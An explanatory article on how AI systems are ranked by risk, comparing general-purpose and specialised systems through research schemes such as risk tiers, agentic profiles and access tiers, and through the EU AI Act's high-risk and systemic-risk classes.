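# Ranking AI system types by risk: how general-purpose and specialised systems are compared

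## What is being compared when AI systems are ranked by risk?

Ranking AI systems by risk means ordering them by how much harm they could do and how likely that harm is. Researchers, regulators and risk analysts all attempt it. The most disputed comparison is between general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and specialised systems, such as trading algorithms and target-recognition software. No ranking is generally accepted, partly because evidence is missing and partly because people who disagree about the order are often ranking different things.

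### Models, systems and generality

A model is the trained mathematical core that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the product built around one or more models. Bengio (2025), in the first *International AI Safety Report*, compares the model to an engine: GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system that runs on it. The rest of the system, which may include a chat window, content filters and connections to other software, matters a good deal for risk. One company can put a model behind a strict filter while another runs the same model unfiltered, with access to its staff's email. A ranking that lists only models does not distinguish between those two products.

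General-purpose AI means a model, or a system built on one, that can do many kinds of task, including some outside its specific training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the same report, contrast it with "narrow AI", which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. "Specialised system" is another name for narrow AI.

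Bengio's 2025 edition classifies an AI system by the model it is built on rather than by its purpose. A general-purpose model remains general-purpose after developers adapt it to a narrower job, whether by training it further on a smaller dataset, wording its instructions carefully or building it into a larger product. Any system based on a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, so an assistant that only changes train tickets is general-purpose AI if a large language model runs it.

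An AI system can count as general-purpose even if all its tasks fall within a single field. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, counts because researchers can adapt it to a range of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small peptides. But in the glossary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe biological AI tools as "specialised AI models", and AlphaFold 3 fits both descriptions reasonably well. Anyone who ranks the two types has to decide where such tools belong, and that decision could change the ranking because biological weapons are among the gravest harms under discussion.

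### What the best-known assessments leave out

The *International AI Safety Reports* assess only general-purpose AI, so they do not compare its risks with those of specialised systems. Governments backed the reports after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the second edition, and over 100 experts contributed to it. Bengio restricted the 2025 edition to general-purpose AI, saying that it had advanced fastest and that researchers had studied its risks less. These reasons do not show that specialised systems are safer, and Bengio did not suggest that they do. In the same passage, he warns that narrow AI can also pose significant risks, including biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations, and he leaves lethal autonomous weapons to other forums.

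Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition further, to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the first edition had covered.

Other international efforts have similar gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also focuses on general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) deals mainly with general-purpose systems too, although the panel acknowledges task-specific AI and warns that the distinction matters for governance. The panel's mandate covers only the "non-military domain", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. So none of these efforts has compared the danger of a language model with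 that of a specialised autonomous weapon.

### Severity, likelihood and exposure

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Severity is how much harm results if a given event happens, and likelihood is the probability of that event over a stated period. For comparing types of AI it helps to separate out a third quantity, exposure: how many people, assets or decisions depend on the system or lie within its reach. (The glossary of the 2026 report also contains the term "AI exposure", but there it means how far AI could affect a particular job.)

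Suppose two identical minibuses have worn brakes, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of brake failure in the coming year. One carries tools across a farm with only the driver aboard, and the other takes sixteen children to school. The likelihood of failure is the same for both, and a crash at a given speed would injure any one person aboard about as badly, but the school minibus puts seventeen people at risk and the farm minibus puts one. If mechanics then trace the fault to a part that the manufacturer fitted to 50,000 minibuses, the problem as a whole is far larger, even though neither of these two vehicles is any more dangerous than before.

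If risk is defined with only two terms, the sixteen children have to be counted as part of severity. The arithmetic still works, but the number of people an AI system can reach may grow a thousandfold without any change to the software, and a separate term makes that growth visible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. By July the United Nations panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion.

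Severity can vary just as widely, because it depends on what people do with the output. The panel gives an example from healthcare. Medical staff use general-purpose AI to summarise and structure information, which cuts the time they spend on paperwork. But one in four chatbot conversations reportedly relates to health or wellness, so people are also consulting the same systems for something close to a diagnosis, where an error can do serious damage.

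### Single systems, whole classes and kinds of harm

A ranking of AI systems by risk can compare single systems or whole classes of systems as deployed. A ranking of single systems compares particular products as configured, such as a drone with a certain warhead and limits on where it may fly, and a chatbot with certain filters. A ranking of classes adds up the risk from every system in use, so it depends on the number of copies as well as the danger of each. One armed autonomous drone can kill more readily than one chatbot, but inspecting a single drone can't show whether all the armed drones in service do more harm in a year than all the chatbots.

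People also rank kinds of harm, and readers easily mistake the result for a ranking of systems. Bengio and colleagues organise their assessment by harm, in three groups: malicious use (fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable behaviour and loss of control), and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices). They do not rank these harms. A ranking that put biological attack first would not show that language models were the most dangerous type of system, because several types might contribute to such an attack and most individual chatbots would contribute nothing.

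Much of the apparent disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. A military analyst might call autonomous weapons the most dangerous AI, while a biosecurity researcher might say the same of language models. Both could be right if the analyst means the damage one system can do on a battlefield and the researcher means the worst event a whole class of systems might help cause.

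### Where the two types overlap

Another difficulty with dividing systems into general-purpose and specialised is that the first term describes what a model can do, while the second in practice often describes what somebody uses it for. The same language model can answer questions in a chat window or, given a goal and some tools, become an agent, a system that works through several steps and acts on files, websites or machines. An army can connect that model to the software that helps staff choose targets, and a trading firm could have it score news headlines and pass the scores to an algorithm that places orders.

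Real products mix the types more thoroughly than that. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe MetaConstellation, a military data platform from Palantir. Its computer-vision models track vehicles and buildings, its language-processing models search text for intelligence, and staff can query it in plain English. It is hard to say whether the platform is general-purpose or specialised. Under Bengio's rule, a system based on a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose, but the rule doesn't specify how large a part of the system that model has to be. Wood and colleagues note in a footnote that a system of another kind may contain a language model for some distinct function, which complicates the ethical and legal questions.

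Nor does a physical body make a system specialised. Bengio and colleagues list robotics and navigation models among the types of general-purpose AI.

It seems safer to describe a system's generality and its use separately, and to give both. A language model can be compared with other systems only once its use is stated, such as answering customers' questions or summarising intelligence for targeting staff.

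### The case against ranking "AI" in general

Wood and colleagues, mostly at Hamburg University of Technology, argue that people should debate, criticise and regulate specific types of AI system and their applications, rather than "AI" as such. They borrow an analogy from the writer Paul Scharre, who sees AI as more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than the railway. It makes little sense to ask how dangerous electricity is without asking whether it powers a reading lamp or an electric fence.

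The evidence is a survey of AI in a single field, the military, covering intelligence analysis, autonomous weapons, aircraft maintenance, wargaming and office email. It shows that objections to one of these systems often don't apply to another. With facial recognition, the worries are false matches and bias. Software that analyses intercepted speech raises few worries about bias based on appearance, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspect if its developers trained it poorly on the dialect. Software that predicts when aircraft need maintenance may learn least about the failures that matter most, because catastrophic failures often destroy the data along with the aircraft. A single rule for "military AI" written with facial recognition in mind would not address that problem.

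AI systems that use similar technology and serve similar employers can also receive nearly opposite verdicts. The US Department of Defense built GAMECHANGER on a large language model to search its own policies. Wood and colleagues think it raises few concerns, because it mostly finds documents and seldom writes them. They are much harsher about language-model tools that draft reports and handle everyday correspondence for the American and German armed forces, and call some of the problems there insurmountable.

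This is a persuasive objection to loose talk about "AI", but a less persuasive one to ranking. Wood and colleagues object to categories that are too coarse, and they themselves rank two types of system by severity. They judge software that recommends targets to be much more fraught than software that only processes intelligence. Both may make exactly the same mistakes, they explain, but the consequences of the output differ.

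Their own categories are also incomplete as a basis for ranking risk. For reasons of length, they leave out the context in which a system operates, while conceding that context usually matters more than the system itself to whether its use is permissible. Even a careful list of system types doesn't establish their risks without the setting and the number of people each system could affect.

Some weaknesses affect a whole class of AI systems. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data compromised a language model, and they infer that virtually all such models are probably at risk. Inspectors who assessed language-model products one at a time might never notice that the products shared a vulnerability.

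A broad ranking can still help people decide where to look first. Bengio and colleagues hope that a clear understanding of risks will let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which requires a rough order to start from. An agency with a few dozen inspectors and thousands of systems to oversee cannot study every system before choosing which to inspect closely. Legislators face the same problem when they write risk tiers into law. They can use a ranking of system types to decide where to require testing and incident reports, and research funders can use it to find types that nobody has examined properly.

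A ranking of AI system types is not a sound basis for approving or rejecting a particular system, because risk varies too widely within each type. An agency that used the ranking this way might approve a badly trained maintenance scheduler because maintenance software ranks low, and delay a document search tool because language models rank high.

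## Which properties of a system are used as criteria?

Ranking system types by risk requires choosing which properties to compare. Researchers have published several sets of criteria, and three of them define levels and tests clearly enough to try on an actual product. One is part of a plan for licensing the most advanced AI, another is a vocabulary for describing agents, and the third is a proposal about who should have access to which models. None was intended to rank systems by danger, but a reader can still classify the same system under more than one of them.

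### Counting strong properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes five risk tiers, numbered RT-0 to RT-4. He wants governments to prevent full "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts. He thinks the most acute risks arise when a system combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote, in March 2025, only humans combined all three to a high degree, and he argues that a machine that did so could replace people wholesale. To assign a tier, a regulator therefore decides whether a system is strong or weak in each property and counts the strong ones.

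A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also qualifies if somebody could easily make it do so. Aguirre gives self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots as examples, and GPT-4 and image classifiers as counter-examples.

A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks outside its specific training, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play many different games, meet this definition. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators do not.

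To count as strongly intelligent, a system must match human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3 (an OpenAI model with extra training in reasoning) meet this criterion. GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

The tier then determines what a developer must do. A "safety case" here is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

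| Risk tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case for national authorities to approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a bounded risk of major harm, plus features such as a permanent kill switch |
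| RT-4 | Over a computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The top tier depends on computing power, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre would ban any model whose training took more than 10^27 FLOP, or that runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, until governments agree to lift the cap. He estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit. Running a similar model at the speed of human reading and writing takes roughly 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second.

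In his table, RT-4 covers "any model that also exceeds" one of these limits. The word "also" might restrict the tier to systems already strong in all three properties, but elsewhere he applies the limits to AI models generally. On that broader reading, a very large model that only answers questions could move directly from RT-2 to RT-4 without becoming more autonomous.

Aguirre concedes that a cap on computing power is a blunt instrument, since computing power is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. He also expects that regulators may have to lower the cap as efficiency improves, citing a finding that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, points out that regulators who use a compute threshold will have to raise it over time or cope with a large number of qualifying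 models. Lowering the cap would increase that number further.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has exceeded a training-compute threshold. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model on at least 10^27 operations before June 2027. It will resolve the question using developers' own statements where they exist and Epoch AI's estimates otherwise. A regulator without the power to demand the figures would have to rely on much the same sources.

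The count produces some odd neighbours. MuZero is strong in generality and intelligence, so it belongs in RT-2. GPT-4 is strong only in generality. Self-driving cars pass the autonomy test and fail the generality test, and unless they also count as expert drivers they stay in RT-1, below a program that plays games. This is less perverse than it looks, given Aguirre's aim. Self-driving cars already face significant regulation, which he would leave in place, and he designed the tiers to catch systems on the way to AGI. But it does mean that the tiers are a poor guide to which systems can hurt people today. (Whether generality adds danger in itself is a separate dispute.)

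Aguirre makes one exception to ranking systems by how many strong properties they have. In a footnote, he writes that an expert AI system for virology "should probably go in a higher tier" even if it is narrow and passive. By the count it would be RT-1, because it is strong only in intelligence. So Aguirre accepts that what a system is good at can matter more than the count, but he gives no rule for deciding which other subjects warrant a higher tier, or how much higher.

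### Profiles instead of tiers

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, where Aguirre uses strong and weak. They call the result the agent's "agentic profile". *Nature* published a later version in August 2026, and its abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, lists the same four properties.

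The autonomy scale in the 2025 paper is adapted from the one that engineers use for self-driving cars. The paper also has scales for goal complexity and generality. In these scales, the "principal" is the person or group that the agent acts for.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any field |
| 1 | Does one task alone | One goal, by a fairly direct route | One task, such as a single game |
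| 2 | Does a range of tasks; principal must be ready to take over | One goal, by a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several fields that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many difficult subgoals | Most human cognitive fields |
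| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy, the ability to perceive and change an environment, is the property most closely tied to risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base it on how much the agent can change and what kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment has firm boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret and act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles objects directly, and the consequences may be irreversible.

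| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the column for agents that only observe, each step down or to the right in the matrix adds one level. An agent with total control of a sealed simulation therefore gets E.3, the same as a weak robot operating in a workshop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that agents confined to simulations may need only basic controls, so equal levels can't mean equal risk. They describe the matrix as a heuristic and efficacy as a "loose proxy" for causal power.

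The matrix also has no obvious row for software that acts directly on other software. For example, an algorithm can trade on a stock exchange, which is not a simulation, without a human intermediary and without moving anything physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use nearly the same case to explain why efficacy matters, contrasting an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. An assessor could defend putting the second adviser in either the mediated or the physical row, and the choice changes its rating by a whole level.

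They profile four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control; and a Waymo self-driving car. The two language models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the profiles still show how the method works.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
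| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rank systems by these profiles or give them a combined score. The closest they come to ordering systems by danger is on efficacy, which they link to higher risk and which is highest for the Waymo car and lowest for AlphaGo. The other properties help with different decisions: autonomy indicates how closely to monitor an agent, goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check that the agent is doing what people want, and generality indicates whether rules for one sector are enough.

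Without weights, one system outranks another only if it scores at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. Three of the six possible pairs can be ranked this way: Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car comes above AlphaGo. The car can't be ranked against either language model because it is ahead on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality. ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo are also incomparable, since AlphaGo has more autonomy. Only one of the four pairs of a general and a specialised system can therefore be ranked without weights. Ranking the other three requires weighing the properties against each other, even if the author doesn't say so.

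New tools, memory or a new place of deployment can change a system's profile a great deal, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress.

### Letting the highest axis decide

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers based on who should be able to use which AI. Tier 1, "AI for Learning", is for systems of deliberately limited capability that anyone may use anonymously. Tier 2, "AI for Exploration", is for research, development and business, with checks on users that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier and high-consequence work. Only vetted organisations would have access, the operator would log their use, and the public could not download the model.

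A regulator would place each system on four axes.

Toh and Jain use three indicators of capability. Training compute sets a minimum, benchmark scores refine it, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks, should count most in deciding between Tiers 2 and 3. They set no numerical cut-offs, referring instead to existing laws and companies' safety frameworks.

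Autonomy runs from level 0 to level 4. A system at level 0 only responds to prompts. At level 1 it uses tools with human confirmation, and at level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it operates for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

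Domain consequence is the axis with no counterpart in Aguirre's count. Toh and Jain list biological design, control of critical infrastructure, defence, aviation, financial market operations and mass communication at scale as high-consequence fields. A system that works in one of these fields warrants a higher tier than a general-purpose system of equal capability, because the worst possible outcome is more severe.

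The usage and safety axis combines a system's declared purpose with its safety record. The declared purpose sets a minimum tier: 1 for general education, 2 for research and development, and 3 for autonomous operation or for operational use in a high-consequence domain. A developer can't lower a system's tier by calling it educational. The safety record affects the conditions of access, and if a developer hasn't yet shown that a system is safe, the system may go up a tier until the developer supplies the evidence.

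Toh and Jain take the highest tier that any axis indicates. In their notation,

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S),

where the four terms are the tiers for capability, autonomy, domain and usage/safety. If three axes point to Tier 1 and one to Tier 3, the system is in Tier 3.

The highest-axis rule works very differently from a count. Under Aguirre's tiers, being narrow always keeps a system out of RT-3, however alarming it is in other ways. Under the highest-axis rule, low scores on other axes can't offset a high one, and being narrow doesn't lower a system's tier, because generality isn't one of the axes. The rule suits cases where a single property could be enough for disaster. However, it loses information, because a system that reaches Tier 3 on one axis ranks level with a system that reaches it on all four. One assessor's overcautious judgement on one axis is also enough to put a system at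 the top.

### Four systems under two schemes

The difference is easiest to see with the same systems in both. Take four hypothetical products, none of them near Aguirre's computing limits.

A chat assistant answers questions and has no tools. Its language model matches human experts in many subjects, but is some way behind the most capable models and has not crossed any threshold for dangerous capability. A general-purpose agent uses the same model but also has a web browser, an email account and permission to run code for hours without approval. A trading bot buys and sells shares by itself within limits its firm has set. A power-grid model forecasts demand and recommends which generators to run, but a human operator decides. Neither the bot nor the grid model contains a language model.

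| System | Risk tier (count of strong properties) | Access tier (highest axis) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without tools | RT-2: generality, intelligence | 2: capability |
| General-purpose agent | RT-3: all three | 3: autonomy, declared use |
| Autonomous trading bot | RT-1: autonomy | 3: autonomy, domain, declared use |
| Advisory power-grid model | RT-0: none | 3: domain, declared use |

The agent ranks first either way. The grid model rises from last place to joint first, while the chat assistant drops from second place to last.

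Several of these placements are debatable. The RT column assumes that neither specialised system matches a human expert at its job. If both do, each moves up one tier, which puts the trading bot level with the chat assistant and the grid model just below them. This is realistic because the intelligence test covers only what a system does best, and narrow systems are often excellent at one thing.

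The chat assistant is harder to classify. As sold, it is RT-2. But Aguirre's test of autonomy includes what someone could easily make a system do, and the agent in the example is the same model with tools added, so on a strict reading both are RT-3. Aguirre classified GPT-4 as weak in autonomy, but he also thought assistants took few actions mainly because they were not yet competent enough, and leading models have since improved greatly at such work.

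Whether a system counts as autonomous depends on the definition an assessor uses. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. A trading bot that places every order without human approval would not qualify if its code is fixed.

In the access column, the chat assistant would rise to Tier 3 if its model were at the frontier, or if an assessor counted an assistant with a very large audience as mass communication at scale. The agent would fall to Tier 2 if users had to approve its plans at checkpoints and its developer did not offer it for autonomous operation.

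The grid model's placement is the most debatable. Toh and Jain list "critical infrastructure control", but a model that only advises does not control anything. The table includes it anyway because the operator uses it to run the grid. Even then, the domain axis only requires a "higher tier" than a comparable general system would get. The rule about declared use raises operational systems in these fields to Tier 3. If the utility used the model only for research, the minimum would be Tier 2.

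Domain explains only part of the reversal. The trading bot would probably reach Tier 3 in any domain, because it operates autonomously and one high axis is enough. The grid model is a clearer test of domain's effect, since it has little autonomy and modest general capability, and only its domain raises its tier. Aguirre's exception for virology suggests that he might move a grid model up too, if he judged the use risky enough. The two schemes would then disagree less than the table implies.

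Toh and Jain define "AI system" as language models and the agents built on them, so applying their tiers to the trading bot and the grid model extends the scheme beyond what they proposed. This wider use of their criteria places an advisory grid model beside a general-purpose agent, a conclusion Toh and Jain did not draw.

### What the criteria leave out

None of these schemes has a separate term for the number of copies in use or the number of people who depend on them. The grid model in the example would get the same tiers whether it served one small island or half a continent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that agents have "dramatic spikes in efficacy" when companies build them into services with hundreds of millions of users, but their matrix has no row or column for recording this. The criterion that comes closest to measuring exposure is mass communication at scale, one of the domains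 on Toh and Jain's list.

Reversibility gets only slightly more attention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it to help distinguish physical environments from simulated ones, and suggest in a footnote that a fuller matrix might include thresholds for reversibility, speed and scale. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, goes further, telling organisations that the risk from an agent's actions depends on factors such as their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. This advice is part of a framework that Singapore announced in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

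Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that its customers' agents take through software. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is only partly reassuring, because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version, and because Anthropic looked at each call in isolation. A series of individually reversible steps may still have a result that is hard to reverse.

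The same data give a reason for caution about using autonomy, the one property all three schemes share, as a criterion. Anthropic had its Claude model score each tool call from 1 to 10, separately for autonomy and risk, then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores within each group. Cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Still, they illustrate that a highly autonomous agent may be doing nothing very dangerous, while a closely supervised one may be handling material where a single mistake matters.

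Speed is a criterion only in Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, which he intends partly to stop AI from operating too quickly. Because the limit applies to computation rather than the pace of decisions, a simple trading bot can use a tiny fraction of the allowed computation and still place orders far faster than any person could review them.

The quality of human oversight may be the most serious omission, because the autonomy scales record whether a person is involved but little about how well that person oversees the system. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, its programming agent, new users turned off approval of each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns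 compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. An assessor who looked only at approvals would conclude that oversight had weakened.

It is just as easy to underrate a system's autonomy. The grid model would stay at autonomy level 0 even if its operator accepted every recommendation within seconds without checking any.

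## How do laws sort AI systems into risk classes?

Legislators, unlike researchers, have to classify borderline systems, because companies need to know which duties apply to their products. The most detailed legal scheme is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It labels systems "high-risk" based on what they are for, and separately labels general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", mainly based on how capable they are. The original draft had no rules for general-purpose models (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*), which helps explain why the two classifications are only loosely connected.

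### High-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are an example. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. That list covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

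Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A failure there could endanger lives and disrupt the economy, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. Point 5 covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Annex III deals with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not list algorithmic trading, which the EU regulates through its financial laws.

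A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile individuals, so it could rarely cover a credit-scoring tool.

The advisory power-grid model from the previous section is hard to classify. It is high-risk only if it counts as a "safety component", and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote that definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for the non-safety side of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A utility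 could argue that the grid model merely optimises performance, and a regulator could reply that a bad recommendation might black out a hospital. Much would then depend on how reliably the human operator catches bad recommendations. The Commission's own example of a safety component is an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

The Act does rank uses to some extent. Article 5 bans certain practices, while some systems that are not high-risk have only transparency duties. On 2 December 2026 a ban took effect on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It can apply to a general-purpose image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An app that undresses people in photographs is therefore in a stricter class than software that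 protects a gas network. Legislators considered more than the size of the worst accident. Recital 28 (one of the numbered explanations before the Act's articles) justifies bans partly because some practices contradict the EU's values.

Most duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed these duties through the Omnibus regulation because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current dates are in that regulation and in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

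| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

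Systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements begin to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A grid operator that installs a system in 2027 could therefore run it for years without the provider having to meet the requirements.

### Models with systemic risk

Under the Act, only general-purpose models can have systemic risk. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, covers risks that are specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose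 models.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, including the size of the model and its training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Act therefore takes account of exposure, which the schemes in the previous section largely left out.

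### One product in both classes

No provision of the Act ranks systemic-risk models against high-risk systems. The provider of a high-risk system must, for instance, control the quality of its data and design the system so that people can oversee it, while the provider of a systemic-risk model must test the model, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for large companies is the same in both classes. Under Articles 99 and 101, it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for using a banned practice is higher, at €35 million or 7%.

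One product can fall into both classes. The European Commission notes that an AI agent may be a high-risk system while the model it runs on has systemic risk. Suppose a software company builds a loan-screening tool on another firm's language model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The tool is high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness, and the software company must ensure it meets the requirements. The model is over the compute threshold, so its developer has separate duties, which the Commission enforces. If one company makes both, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises the tool as well. Under the Omnibus, however, national authorities supervise some systems, including critical infrastructure systems and certain systems that financial institutions provide.

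Classification can also depend on how the provider describes its product. According to the law firm William Fry, the main test in the Commission's draft guidelines is the purpose stated in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. If a broad purpose includes one high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk. For example, an assistant that its provider advertises for summarising documents and assessing borrowers would be high-risk, but the same software advertised only for summarising documents would not.

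The four hypothetical products from the previous section would probably come out as follows.

| System | Class by use | Class of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without tools | Not high-risk, unless its stated purpose includes a listed use | Systemic risk, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP |
| General-purpose agent | Not high-risk, unless its stated purpose includes a listed use | Systemic risk, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP |
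| Autonomous trading bot | Not high-risk | None: not general-purpose |
| Advisory power-grid model | High-risk, if it counts as a safety component | None: not general-purpose |

The chat assistant and the agent get the same result, even though the agent can run code for hours without approval and ranked first, or joint first, under both Aguirre's count and Toh and Jain's highest-axis rule. Autonomy is one of the criteria for designating a model, but the two products share a model, so this criterion cannot distinguish them. If that model is over the threshold, the Commission does not need to designate it at all.

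### Why the Act leaves out weapons

Article 2(3) of the Act, quoted by Verfassungsblog, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, in the Council of the EU's text of the Act, gives two reasons: national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, and international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Both reasons concern who should make the rules, and the recital does not suggest that military systems are low-risk. Annex III includes credit scoring but not autonomous weapons, so it should not be read as a list of the most dangerous AI.

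The exclusion depends on a system's use rather than its design. An army's use of civilian image-recognition software is outside the Act, but a military surveillance system comes under the Act if a police force starts using it for ordinary law enforcement. The boundary is not always clear because, according to Verfassungsblog, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

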